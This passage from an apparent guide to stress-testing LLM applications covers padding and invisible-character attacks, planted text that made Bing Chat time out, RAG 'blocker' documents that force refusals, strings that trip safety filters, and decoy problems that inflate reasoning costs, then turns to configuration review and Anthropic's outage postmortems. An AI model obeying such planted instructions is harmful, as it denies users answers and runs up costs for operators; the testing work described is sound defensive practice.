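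Chroma's *Context Rot* covers somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chroma kept the tasks simple, such as copying a series of repeated words, and changed only the length of the input. Performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly. The report also criticises the common "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one known sentence in a long document. Near-perfect scores on that test are weak evidence of how a model will do on harder tasks, which fits what Du and colleagues found. Chroma sells software that selects short passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in this result. That is one more reason for buyers to repeat the test on their own documents.

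### Characters that people don't notice

Computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on screen. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are an example. Other characters have no visible shape at all. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) sorted these changes into four kinds:

- invisible characters between visible ones
- look-alike characters, called homoglyphs
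- control characters that make text appear in a different order from the one in the file
- deletion characters, which hide a stored letter from the reader but not from the software

All four affect the step before attention, when software splits the text into tokens. "Termination" may be one or two common tokens, but with an invisible character in the middle it becomes a sequence of fragments the model has rarely seen. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes this effect on a fact-checking system built on an older language model. Unfamiliar characters became an "unknown" token or the wrong word fragments, often in the names and main verbs the claim depended on. The changes also affected the search for evidence, so the system could fail to find a document as well as misread it. An LLM application that retrieves passages from a knowledge base has a similar weakness.

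Boucher and colleagues found that one such change could noticeably weaken a vulnerable system and that three could make most systems useless. In one example, a system rated an insult 96.8% likely to be toxic, but only 8.2% likely after the researchers added deletion characters. In another, the account number in a payment instruction appeared on screen as 1234, but its digits were stored in reverse order, so the French translation gave 4321. The researchers tested translators, toxicity filters and other language systems from before ChatGPT, including commercial services from Microsoft and Google.

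Most current language models can split an unfamiliar character into smaller units instead of replacing it with "unknown", and they have seen more odd text in training. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models read many look-alike characters as the originals, but that most failed to recognise one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. The researchers chose characters by asking models about them and keeping those the models didn't recognise, so the study is good evidence that weak spots exist but can't be used to estimate how many there are.

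*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied the same four kinds of change to program code given to GPT models. Code is a natural target because changing one character in a variable's name makes it a different variable, even though a human reviewer sees no difference.

### A test for a contract summariser

Suppose a contract summariser has to report the notice period, the renewal date and every termination clause. An alteration is suitable for a paired test if a lawyer reading the altered contract on the page would give the same three answers. Automatic alterations may not meet this condition. Among the failed problems in the study by Rajeev and colleagues, about 40% of the automatic alterations had changed the question.

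| Kind of change | Usually leaves the answer alone | May change it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentences | A fact about animals, with no dates, sums or names | A remark about another agreement between the same firms |
| Length | Blank lines, or an unrelated brochure as an annex | General terms that might legally apply |
| Characters | An invisible character inside "termination" | A look-alike digit that some readers take for a different one |

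*MSCR* (2025) found that changing a single word in a maths question lowered the accuracy of nearly all of the twelve models tested. Replacing words is riskier than adding irrelevant text, though, because it can change the correct answer. In a contract, for example, one word can turn a duty into an option, and a summariser that then gives a different summary may be right.

Some control characters change the order in which text is displayed, so a contract can show a notice period of 12 days while the file stores the digits as 21. The tester needs to decide before the test which number counts as correct. A client signs what is on the page, so the lawyer marking the answers should treat 12 as the correct answer.

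Testing only one amount of added text can miss the point at which accuracy begins to fall. Four levels and a clean version are usually enough to show how accuracy changes. A tester might add 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, then as much as the application will accept. The first step should be small, because Du and colleagues found that much of the loss in small models came within 7,000 tokens. For irrelevant sentences, the levels could be one, three, ten and thirty. For altered characters, they could be one change in a key term, then three, then ten, then every occurrence of every key term.

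The same contracts should appear at every level. Position matters too, but testing every level in every position would take 4,800 runs with 200 contracts, two kinds of padding, four levels and three positions, not counting clean runs. It takes fewer runs to test all levels in one position, and then test the other positions only at the level where accuracy starts to fall.

The tester plots accuracy on the vertical axis and the amount added on the horizontal one, with equal steps for each fourfold increase and the clean score at the far left. Each kind of padding gets its own line with error bars, and a second clean run shows how far the score moves by chance. Invented results for 200 contracts might look like this:

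| Tokens added | Blank space | Unrelated brochure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 92% | 86% |
| 32,000 | 87% | 72% |

At 32,000 tokens, blank space lowers the score by 7 points and the brochure lowers it by 22. The 15-point difference is roughly the effect of the brochure's content. A length limit would help in both cases. If blank space had not lowered the score, removing irrelevant annexes might have been enough.

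A gradual decline like this one probably comes from the model. A sudden drop at one length suggests the application's software cuts off long documents, so the end of the contract never reaches the model. A flat line for blank space may also mean that the software strips out the spaces. The log of the text that reached the model shows whether either happened. It also helps to plot the three answers separately, because a summariser can keep reporting the notice period correctly while it loses half the termination clauses.

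Testers can use the tool garak to generate the character alterations. One of its modules, based on work by Boucher and colleagues, alters prompts with invisible characters, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions. The tester still has to supply the contracts and the right answers.

### Ordinary unreliability or an attack

Someone could object that these failures are ordinary language model errors rather than attacks. Legitimate contracts are often long, people paste text with odd characters from old PDFs, and nobody intends the resulting errors. Irrelevant text also doesn't steer the model toward a chosen answer, so an applicant who pads a résumé with trivia might cause the screener to reject it.

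The objection is right about many individual failures. But the same weakness allows an attack if someone who controls the input can deliberately cause an error that benefits them, and if the effect is larger than the variation between clean runs.

An attacker who only needs the application to miss something doesn't have to control which error it makes. A spammer, for example, benefits from any misreading that gets a message past the filter. A supplier who writes a contract may gain if the client's summariser omits the automatic renewal clause, and can put altered characters in that clause.

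Even a small loss in performance can help an attacker who has many attempts. Suppose a filter's catch rate falls from 99% to 97%, which most operators would hardly notice. A spammer who sends 100,000 messages now gets 3,000 through instead of 1,000. The same drop would help someone with one contract and one attempt very little.

There is good evidence that attackers use altered characters deliberately. Boucher and colleagues mention extortion emails containing invisible characters, which spam-filter developers discussed in 2018. *Fall of Giants* (2021) cites a phishing method, also from 2018, in which attackers put invisible characters into malicious links and got past Microsoft's protection for Office 365. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters also survive delivery by SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages look the same on Android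 phones and iPhones.

There is less evidence of attackers using irrelevant text. The closest cases are the two scam emails padded with a newsletter and a novel, and Sublime caught both. The studies of length measure a weakness but don't report anyone exploiting it. If a supplier buried a clause under annexes, it would be hard to tell whether the target was a summariser, since suppliers did that to human readers long before summarisers existed.

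An operator can measure the loss without knowing whether anyone caused it on purpose, because the paired test is the same either way. The motive does affect how the operator should respond. If someone planted the characters, the operator should also check other documents from that sender. If the summariser fails on an honest 200-page contract, nobody attacked it, and the fault is in a configuration that accepts documents longer than the application can handle.

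## Testing for forced refusals, delays and empty answers

An application can also fail by giving no useful answer, which in security terms is damage to availability. It may decline a legitimate question, take so long that the user gives up, or return a blank. A test that counts only right and wrong answers can miss these failures, because a refusal can look like caution, and a correct answer counts as correct even if it took two minutes and cost several times the usual amount.

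### The Bing Chat tests of 2023

Greshake and colleagues tried several attacks of this kind on the Bing Chat sidebar. In one, they put text on the open web page that gave the chatbot a time-consuming task to finish before answering. The text described a loop, so it could be short. The user saw none of the work, and Bing Chat often timed out without answering. Another attack used a special marker that the chatbot could not repeat, and the user often got a list of links with no text.

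Two more attacks interfered with the search. In one, the model replaced the letters of its search query with look-alikes, so the query seemed normal on screen but returned useless results. In the other, it had to insert invisible characters into the search results before using them. Bing Chat sometimes made up an answer after either attack, and after an altered query it could cite an unrelated page. A made-up answer is worse for the user than a time-out, which the user can recognize as a failure. A tester should check whether the cited pages support the answer.

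The researchers ran these demonstrations on their own local pages and measured no success rates. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on current products, but similar text now appears on real websites. Unit 42 lists denial of service among the aims it found in 2026, and its classification includes requests to repeat a word thousands of times and text meant to trigger safety filters so that an assistant refuses to read the page. Some of these site owners may only want to keep AI systems away from their content.

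The base models have also changed since 2023, when an attacker had to instruct the model to do a background task. Many models now reason at length without being asked, and an attacker can exploit this.

### Documents that block an answer

An application usually searches its knowledge base for the few documents closest in meaning to the question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding a single "blocker" document can stop the model from answering, even when the other retrieved documents contain the answer. The blocker document starts with a copy of the expected question so that it gets retrieved. The rest leads the model to decline on the grounds that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading.

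The researchers wrote this second part as an order to the model, had another language model write it, or searched for it by trial and error. The search began with 50 meaningless tokens. In each round, it tried 32 replacements for one token, asked the application the question with each, and kept the version whose answer was closest to a refusal. The attacker needs only to edit one document and read the answers, without knowing anything about the model. But the search took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 queries for each blocked question, and an operator has a fair chance of noticing that many.

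The tests used six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of two collections. Depending on the model and setting, the trial-and-error documents blocked 28% to 73% of the questions the application had answered before. Orders blocked anywhere from about 5% to 90%.

The documents rarely worked on a model they were not made for. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked 0% to 13% of questions. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions each, and blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, and all three models are now old.

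The attacker also has to guess the question's wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. The most exposed applications are therefore those that ask fixed questions, such as a compliance tool that asks the same 40 questions about every supplier's documents. Shafran and colleagues mention attackers with something to hide, such as a business owner who wants bad reviews left out of a summary or an employee who wants to suppress customer complaints.

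A tester can check for forced refusals by adding one blocker document for each of the application's standard questions. The blocker repeats the question and implies that nobody can answer it. A control document repeats the question but continues with harmless text. If the control causes just as many refusals, they probably occur because the added document pushes a useful one out of the retrieved set. Shafran and colleagues checked for this and found that the blocker's content was responsible.

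### Harmless requests that trip a safety filter

Many applications pass each request through a safety filter, often a separate small model that labels it safe or unsafe. A false positive occurs when the filter labels a harmless request unsafe. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that would cause false positives when added to almost any request. They started from a forbidden request and repeatedly replaced and deleted words, keeping versions that were shorter and harder to recognise but still set off the filter.

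They tried the strings on general questions, programming, maths, logic and reading tasks that the filter had labelled safe. An attacker with full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, could make it block over 97% of these requests with strings of about 30 characters. Without that knowledge, the rate was 51% to 87%, depending on where the string was in the request. On GPT-4o, which learned to refuse in training, the rate was below 16%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protected GPT-4o, but it isn't a reasoning model like o1, so the cause remains uncertain.

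In their main scenario, the attacker alters the template that a user's software wraps around every request. This requires a break-in or a malicious download, and someone with that much access could probably do worse. Planting a forbidden request in a document that the application retrieves is easier, but *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) explains that the model may ignore the request and answer the user from the other retrieved passages. The attacker therefore has to draw the model's attention to the request.

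These refusals can also happen without an attacker. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off a filter for sexual content. A pharmacy has good reason to include fatal doses in its knowledge base, and these might cause similar refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces a benchmark that suits such cases. It pairs harmless questions with a mixture of harmless and harmful documents, and varies the subject, the number of harmful documents and their arrangement. An operator could do the same with documents from the application's knowledge base.

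The test log should record which component refused the request, because changing the system prompt is unlikely to fix a block by the filter, and changing the filter won't fix a refusal by the model.

### Problems that keep a model reasoning

Suppliers bill for reasoning tokens, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer, but often hide them from users. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put a decoy problem into material that an application retrieves. The model solves the decoy, then answers the user's question, usually correctly. The user sees only a delay, and on a free or flat-fee service the operator pays for the extra tokens.

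Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the hardest problems weren't the best decoys. Kumar and colleagues think long tasks with many small, checkable steps work best because the model keeps verifying its work and backtracking. The decoy also needs an apparent reason to be there, or the model tends to skip it. The researchers supplied one by making a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's result.

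They ran a general-purpose decoy on nine models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question for o1.

| Task | Clean | With decoy | Added | Multiple of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 |
| General factual questions | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 |
| Placing objects | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 |
| Allocating people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 |
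| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 |

The decoy added 6,000 to 7,000 tokens whatever the task, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to the cost than the paper's headline figure of a 46-fold increase. The multiple is high for the short passages mainly because those questions needed so little reasoning without the decoy. A decoy tailored to the page can add more tokens. GPT-5 went from 560 tokens to about 3,600 with a general decoy and 13,600 with a tailored one.

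Accuracy mostly held up, but on the murder mysteries it fell for eight of the nine models, and the average change was a loss of 5.6 percentage points. This is only weak evidence of a downgrade in accuracy, because each model had only 50 mysteries and this was the worst of the five tasks.

A later version of the paper adds tests of coding agents. With a decoy in a skill file (reusable instructions for an agent), reasoning tokens rose 4.3-fold for OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold for Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold for OpenCode, an open-source agent, running the model Kimi K2.6. All the agents still passed every test of their code. The abstract gives the maximum increase in tokens as 17-fold, which doesn't match these figures.

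Measuring only reasoning tokens can understate the effect. When the decoy was in a project's README file, Claude Code's reasoning tokens rose only 1.4-fold, but its output tokens rose from 2,495 to 6,464. Agents under attack often wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

There is good evidence that newer models remain open to the attack, but weaker evidence for Kumar and colleagues' further conclusion that they are more vulnerable than older ones. On the factual questions with a decoy, GPT-5 used more tokens than the older o3-mini (3,610 against 2,180), though the two used almost the same number without one. On the short passages, GPT-5 used fewer (2,940 against 4,900). Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, used 2.3 times as many tokens under attack as Claude 3.7, but some of the difference may be because it reasons longer on every task.

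Several papers from 2026 study this problem in an agent's tools. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious tool server that leads agents through long chains of calls but still delivers the right result. *Clawdrain* (2026) disguises the waste as a multi-stage verification procedure with retries, and raised consumption to between 2 and 16 times the baseline. In one case, *OverServe* (2026) gave an agent a truthfully described tool for checking the status of a background process. The agent called it 38 times in a run of 42 calls, when the job would have taken five calls without the amplification.

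Models can also reason for too long without any attack. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that some produce long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a finding that models may repeat the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary fact, instead of saying they can't answer it. A contract with a missing page is therefore a useful test case.

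### What to record

Each clean and altered run needs the same measurements:

- the share of legitimate requests that the application refuses
- the 95th-percentile response time, which 95% of requests stay within
- input, reasoning and output tokens, and the cost per request
- the share of empty or cut-off answers
- the share of correct answers

Refusals are hard to count because models word them in many different ways, often repeating much of the question, as Shafran and colleagues found. One refusal had a similarity score of 0.78 with the normal answer and only 0.34 with the refusal that the attacker was aiming for, so a program that measures similarity would probably have counted it as an answer. The researchers used a language model as a judge, together with a search for "I don't know". When people check the judge's accuracy, they should include answers that mention the right subject but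 don't answer the question.

The next table shows possible measurements for an application that answers questions about contracts. **All figures in this example are invented.** The tester asks the same 200 legitimate questions in each condition.

| | Clean | Blocker documents | Filter-tripping text | Decoy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3% | 42% | 23% | 3% |
| Empty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
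| Wrong | 6% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Correct | 91% | 53% | 71% | 79% |
| 95th-percentile time | 14 s | 12 s | 13 s | 100 s |
| Average cost per request | 2.3 cents | 2.1 cents | 1.8 cents | 9.3 cents |

The blocker documents and the filter-tripping text make the application slightly faster and cheaper, because a refusal is shorter than an answer and a filter may stop the request before the main model runs. An operator who watched only speed and cost would see an improvement. The decoys hardly affect refusals.

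The costs follow from the token counts. Suppose a request has 8,000 input tokens at $2 per million, and the clean application produces 700 tokens of reasoning and answer at $10 per million. The cost is

$$\frac{8{,}000\times \$2+700\times \$10}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$0.023$$

A decoy adds 7,000 reasoning tokens, which raises the cost of the request by 7 cents, from 2.3 to 9.3 cents. It also adds a few input tokens, too few to include in this example. The model generates 11 times as many tokens, but the cost only quadruples because the input costs the same as before. The cost per correct answer, which is the cost per request divided by the share of correct answers, rises from 2.5 to 11.8 cents.

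Suppose the application handles 100,000 requests a month and 3% of them retrieve a document with a decoy. The bill rises by $210, from $2,300 to $2,510, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth. The month's 95th-percentile time would barely change, because the slow requests all fall within the slowest 5%. A paired test makes the effect obvious because every altered request contains the decoy.

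Many applications limit how many tokens a model may generate. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the user gets an incomplete or empty answer, and Kumar and colleagues warn that somebody may still have to pay for it. In the example, a limit of 4,000 tokens would reduce the cost of an affected request to 5.6 cents, but the answer would usually be blank. If the user tries again and gets another blank answer, the two requests cost 11.2 cents, more than the slow answer would have cost. A test of a token limit should therefore include the retries that real users would make.

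*Clawdrain* also recommends recording whether the application recovers. Tool responses can stay in an agent's context and go back to the model at every later step, so the tester should follow the altered question with a clean one in the same session, then ask the clean one again in a fresh session. If the application is slow only in the old session, the leftover text is probably the cause.

Delays can also affect users who send ordinary requests. In a simulation for *RECUR* (2026), prompts that sent models into reasoning loops cut tokens processed per second by about 90%. An operator who runs a model on its own servers should therefore send ordinary requests alongside the altered ones and time both.

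### The trade-off with stricter filters

A stricter safety filter stops more jailbreaks but can make forced refusals easier. Suppose a filter scores each request for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at or above a threshold. A disguised jailbreak scores 65, and a harmless question scores 20 until text planted by an attacker raises it to 60. With the threshold at 70, both requests get through. Lowering it to 55 stops the jailbreak but also lets the attacker get the harmless question refused.

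Shafran and colleagues found some evidence of this in real models. Of the three 7B models they compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall rating on the safety benchmark DecodingTrust and was the easiest to block. On another benchmark, SALAD-bench, the two Llama 2 models ranked safest, followed by Llama 3. The two Llama 2 models and Llama 3.1 were the three easiest to block.

This evidence comes from only a handful of models, and the safest-rated ones all come from Meta, so something else about them could be responsible. Llama-2-7B was also easier to block than the other two 7B models when the target refusal claimed a lack of information, which has little to do with safety. So caution about harmful content can't be the whole explanation, but a general tendency to refuse might be.

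Defending a filter against forced refusals can make it less accurate. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences on the filters they had attacked. Both reduced forced refusals, but even with no attack, the defended filters caught less than 30% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of the harmless ones.

The trade-off applies to adjusting a given filter. A filter that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could stop more jailbreaks and also block fewer legitimate requests. To compare settings, a tester can run three sets of requests at each setting: known jailbreaks, legitimate requests, and the same legitimate requests with text added to trigger the filter. If a stricter setting stops 5% more of the jailbreaks but causes planted text to block 30% more of the legitimate requests, that might be acceptable for a public chatbot but probably not for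 a hospital's drug-information service.

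## Checking the configuration and the model behind the application

A paired test changes the input and keeps the configuration fixed, whereas in a configuration review the reviewer runs the same clean tasks before and after changing one part of the configuration.

It makes sense to check the system prompt first, then the tools, the knowledge base, the model version and its settings, and finally the supplier. The developer can read and change the system prompt in minutes, but can observe the supplier's servers only through the answers they return. Starting with the supplier also risks a false accusation, because a changed prompt or setting can make an unchanged model look like a different one. Before changing anything, the reviewer should save the prompt exactly as the application sends it, the list of tools with their descriptions, the files in the knowledge base, and the model's full name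 and settings.

### The system prompt

The easiest check is to compare the system prompt with the written definition of the core function. For example, a screener's prompt may still describe last year's vacancy or require a degree the employer no longer asks for.

Conflicting instructions are harder to spot because each may be reasonable by itself. Suppose one instruction is to reject anyone who lacks any of the five requirements, and a later one, added after a complaint, is to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. An applicant who clearly meets all five passes under both, but one who lists "several years" of experience for a job that requires five years could be rejected under the first and accepted under the second.

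To find such conflicts, the reviewer can check each pair of instructions for a case where obeying one means disobeying the other. Twenty instructions make 190 pairs, but most take only a few seconds to check. The reviewer turns each conflict into a new test case and runs it perhaps 20 times. If the verdict keeps changing, the model may be following different instructions on different runs. If the firm's own experts can't agree on the right verdict either, the fault is in the firm's criteria, which the prompt repeats.

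Zhang and colleagues surveyed 11,176 system prompts that were public on AgentBuilder. They gave each prompt four scores:

- target, for how clearly the prompt describes the application's purpose, calculated from how varied its content is and how many of its words are close in meaning to a list of typical terms
- process, for how well it sets out steps, calculated from words such as "first", numbered markers, connectives and clauses
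- capability, for which GPT-4o-mini rated the level of detail from 1 to 5, multiplied by the number of abilities the prompt lists
- constraint, for which the same model rated from 1 to 5 how firmly each limit requires a refusal, with the ratings added up

They scaled each of the four scores to between 0 and 100 and averaged them with equal weights. The averages ranged from 2.55 to 78.41, and 48.62% of the prompts scored below 50. Prompts scored higher on purpose and abilities than on steps, where most had little more than simple numbering. 43.41% of the prompts, or about 4,850, contained no capability constraint.

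The survey measured how applications were configured, not whether they got worse at their core function. A translation application whose prompt sets no limits may translate well, although it will probably write programs too. The researchers also rewrote some weak prompts and counted the out-of-scope tasks that the applications then refused, but they did not measure accuracy on tasks within scope.

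A high score wouldn't guarantee good work either, because adding more limits raises the score. Five weak limits rated 2 each add up to 10, while one firm instruction to refuse everything outside the task gets 5. Two contradictory limits still count as two. Three volunteers checked the scores for 100 prompts, and a majority accepted them for 92 of the prompts. This suggests that the method applies its own criteria fairly consistently, but it isn't evidence that applications with higher scores give more correct answers.

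Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, includes a measured loss of quality from a single instruction. To make a wordy new model, Opus 4.7, more concise, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 16 April. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

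Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error, or say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points. When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a small drop by chance, though seeing the same drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The result is still a good reason to test instructions about style and length as carefully as instructions about the task.

Any developer can use ablation, but small losses take many tasks to detect. If answers changed as often as in the earlier example of 400 résumés, a 3-point margin of error would require about 640 tasks, and the test would still miss a real drop of exactly 3 points about half the time. Removing one line at a time can also miss lines that are harmful only in combination, and Anthropic reports that its line did damage in combination with other prompt changes. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the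 full prompt with a minimal one that contains only the task, the criteria and the output format. If the minimal prompt does better, the reviewer can put back half of the other lines, test again, and keep halving until only the harmful ones are left.

### Tools and the knowledge base

Zhang and colleagues judged from names and descriptions that 117 (45.35%) of the 258 AgentBuilder applications with the map plugin had no use for it. Those 117 are about 1% or less of the AgentBuilder applications in the survey, but the count covers only one plugin, and other unnecessary tools may be more common.

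Again, the survey found a flaw in the configuration but didn't measure its effect on answers. A surplus tool could do harm because its description takes up part of the input, the model may call it at the wrong moment, and its output can mislead the model. Even a tool with an accurate description can waste a lot of work, as when the agent in *OverServe* called a status tool 38 times.

The reviewer should count how often the application calls each tool during the test tasks, then remove the tools one at a time and rerun the tasks. Suppose a divorce-counselling application answers 176 of 200 questions correctly with the map plugin and 184 without it. The plugin may be lowering accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the reviewer needs to know how many answers changed in each direction before concluding that. A tool that nobody needs should be removed whatever the result, because the application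 loses nothing and an attacker can no longer exploit the tool.

Odd tool calls can come from lost reasoning as well as from too many tools. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained of strange tool choices. Anthropic traced them to a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the model no longer had a record of why it had started a task.

An application can also lack something it needs. In the survey, 7,458 AgentBuilder applications had no plugin, knowledge base or fixed workflow. Zhang and colleagues report this as 65.89%, which implies a total of about 11,300, half the number they collected from the platform. On Coze the share was 28%. Many of these applications may need nothing beyond the base model, but one that quotes prices without a price list will probably make them up. For each test task, the reviewer can list the facts a correct answer depends on and check that the application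 can get them.

For a knowledge base, the log should record which passages the software retrieved for each task. Let $r$ be the share of tasks for which it finds the right passage, $a_1$ the accuracy when it does, and $a_0$ the accuracy when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then

$$r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0$$

Suppose the search finds the right passage for $r=80\%$ of questions, and the model answers $a_1=95\%$ of questions correctly with that passage and $a_0=20\%$ without it. The application then gets 80% of its answers right. Raising $a_1$ to 98% with a better model would add 2.4 percentage points, while raising $r$ to 95% with a better search would add more than 11. The reviewer can estimate $a_1$ by adding the right passage to the input by hand.

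This calculation assumes that the information in the right passage is correct. If last year's price list is still in the knowledge base, the software may retrieve it and the model may quote it accurately, and a marker who checks the answer against the file will find no error. The right answers must therefore come from outside the knowledge base. Searching for files that cover the same subject but have different dates also helps, because the application may retrieve any of them.

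### The model version and its settings

Model names often leave out the exact version. A supplier can move an undated name to a newer release, so an application can end up running on a different model without anyone editing it. A dated name, such as the "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" that Zhang and colleagues used to score the prompts in their survey, identifies one release. The reviewer should check which model name the software sends and, if the response includes one, whether the two match.

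The record should also include the temperature, which controls how much chance there is in the choice of words, and the limits on output length and on how long the model reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that somebody who doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether a low score comes from a high setting or from a different model.

Two of the three changes that Anthropic blamed for the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 concerned the handling of reasoning, and the third was the length limit in the system prompt. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much the worse results would matter to users. It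 announced the change in the program, and users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most left the new default in place, and the company restored the old one on 7 April.

The other change, made on 26 March, was meant to have Claude Code delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a fault, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the fault. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

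Both changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The three changes had different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Such complaints don't measure accuracy, but Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults.

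The three changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications, but not the API, through which other companies' software calls the models directly. All three were in the software around the model, so a developer who had recorded only the model's name would have found no change in that record. The record should therefore also include the version of any toolkit. Sending the same tasks straight to the API, with the same prompt and settings, can show whether the fault is in the toolkit or in the model. If users often return to old sessions, some test tasks should resume a session after a long pause.

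### Faults on the supplier's servers

An application's answers can change even when its software and dated model name stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults on its servers that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while customers kept requesting the same models.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. The fault was much rarer on the platforms of Anthropic's cloud partners, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

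A small share of requests can reach a large share of users because each user sends many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, somebody who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one:

$$1-(1-0.008)^{45}\approx 0.30$$

The requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users were therefore affected much more than the average suggests, while others noticed nothing.

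The two other faults affected how Claude's servers chose each word. One, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. The other appeared when a new version of Anthropic's code exposed an old error in a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for the chips. This sometimes removed the most probable next word from the options. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

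The table gives the dates of all six changes in the two investigations and the number of days from each change to the first fix or reversal.

| Change | Models affected | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with rollout until 18 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
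| Most probable word dropped | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit in the prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

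Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. According to Anthropic, its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

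An application developer would have been even less likely to notice the routing fault early. At a rate of 0.8%, one or two of 200 test tasks would have gone to the wrong servers, lowering accuracy by at most one point. At the peak rate of 16%, about 32 tasks would have gone to the wrong servers, enough to notice if many of those answers were wrong. A run in a single session might also have gone entirely to one kind of server, so the reviewer should use fresh sessions and spread the tasks over several days and times of day.

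A supplier's status page can explain a drop in quality that a developer has already found, but it may come too late to warn them. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status entry for this incident, added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, more than two weeks after that fault had begun. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the last part of the routing fix reached Amazon Bedrock.

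Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither includes the overall loss of accuracy for customers. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders can't easily verify. The accounts include dates, shares of requests and the company's own mistakes, so they are good evidence that a careful supplier can miss a decline for weeks. Anthropic doesn't necessarily have more such faults than suppliers that publish less.

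### A cheaper model under the same name

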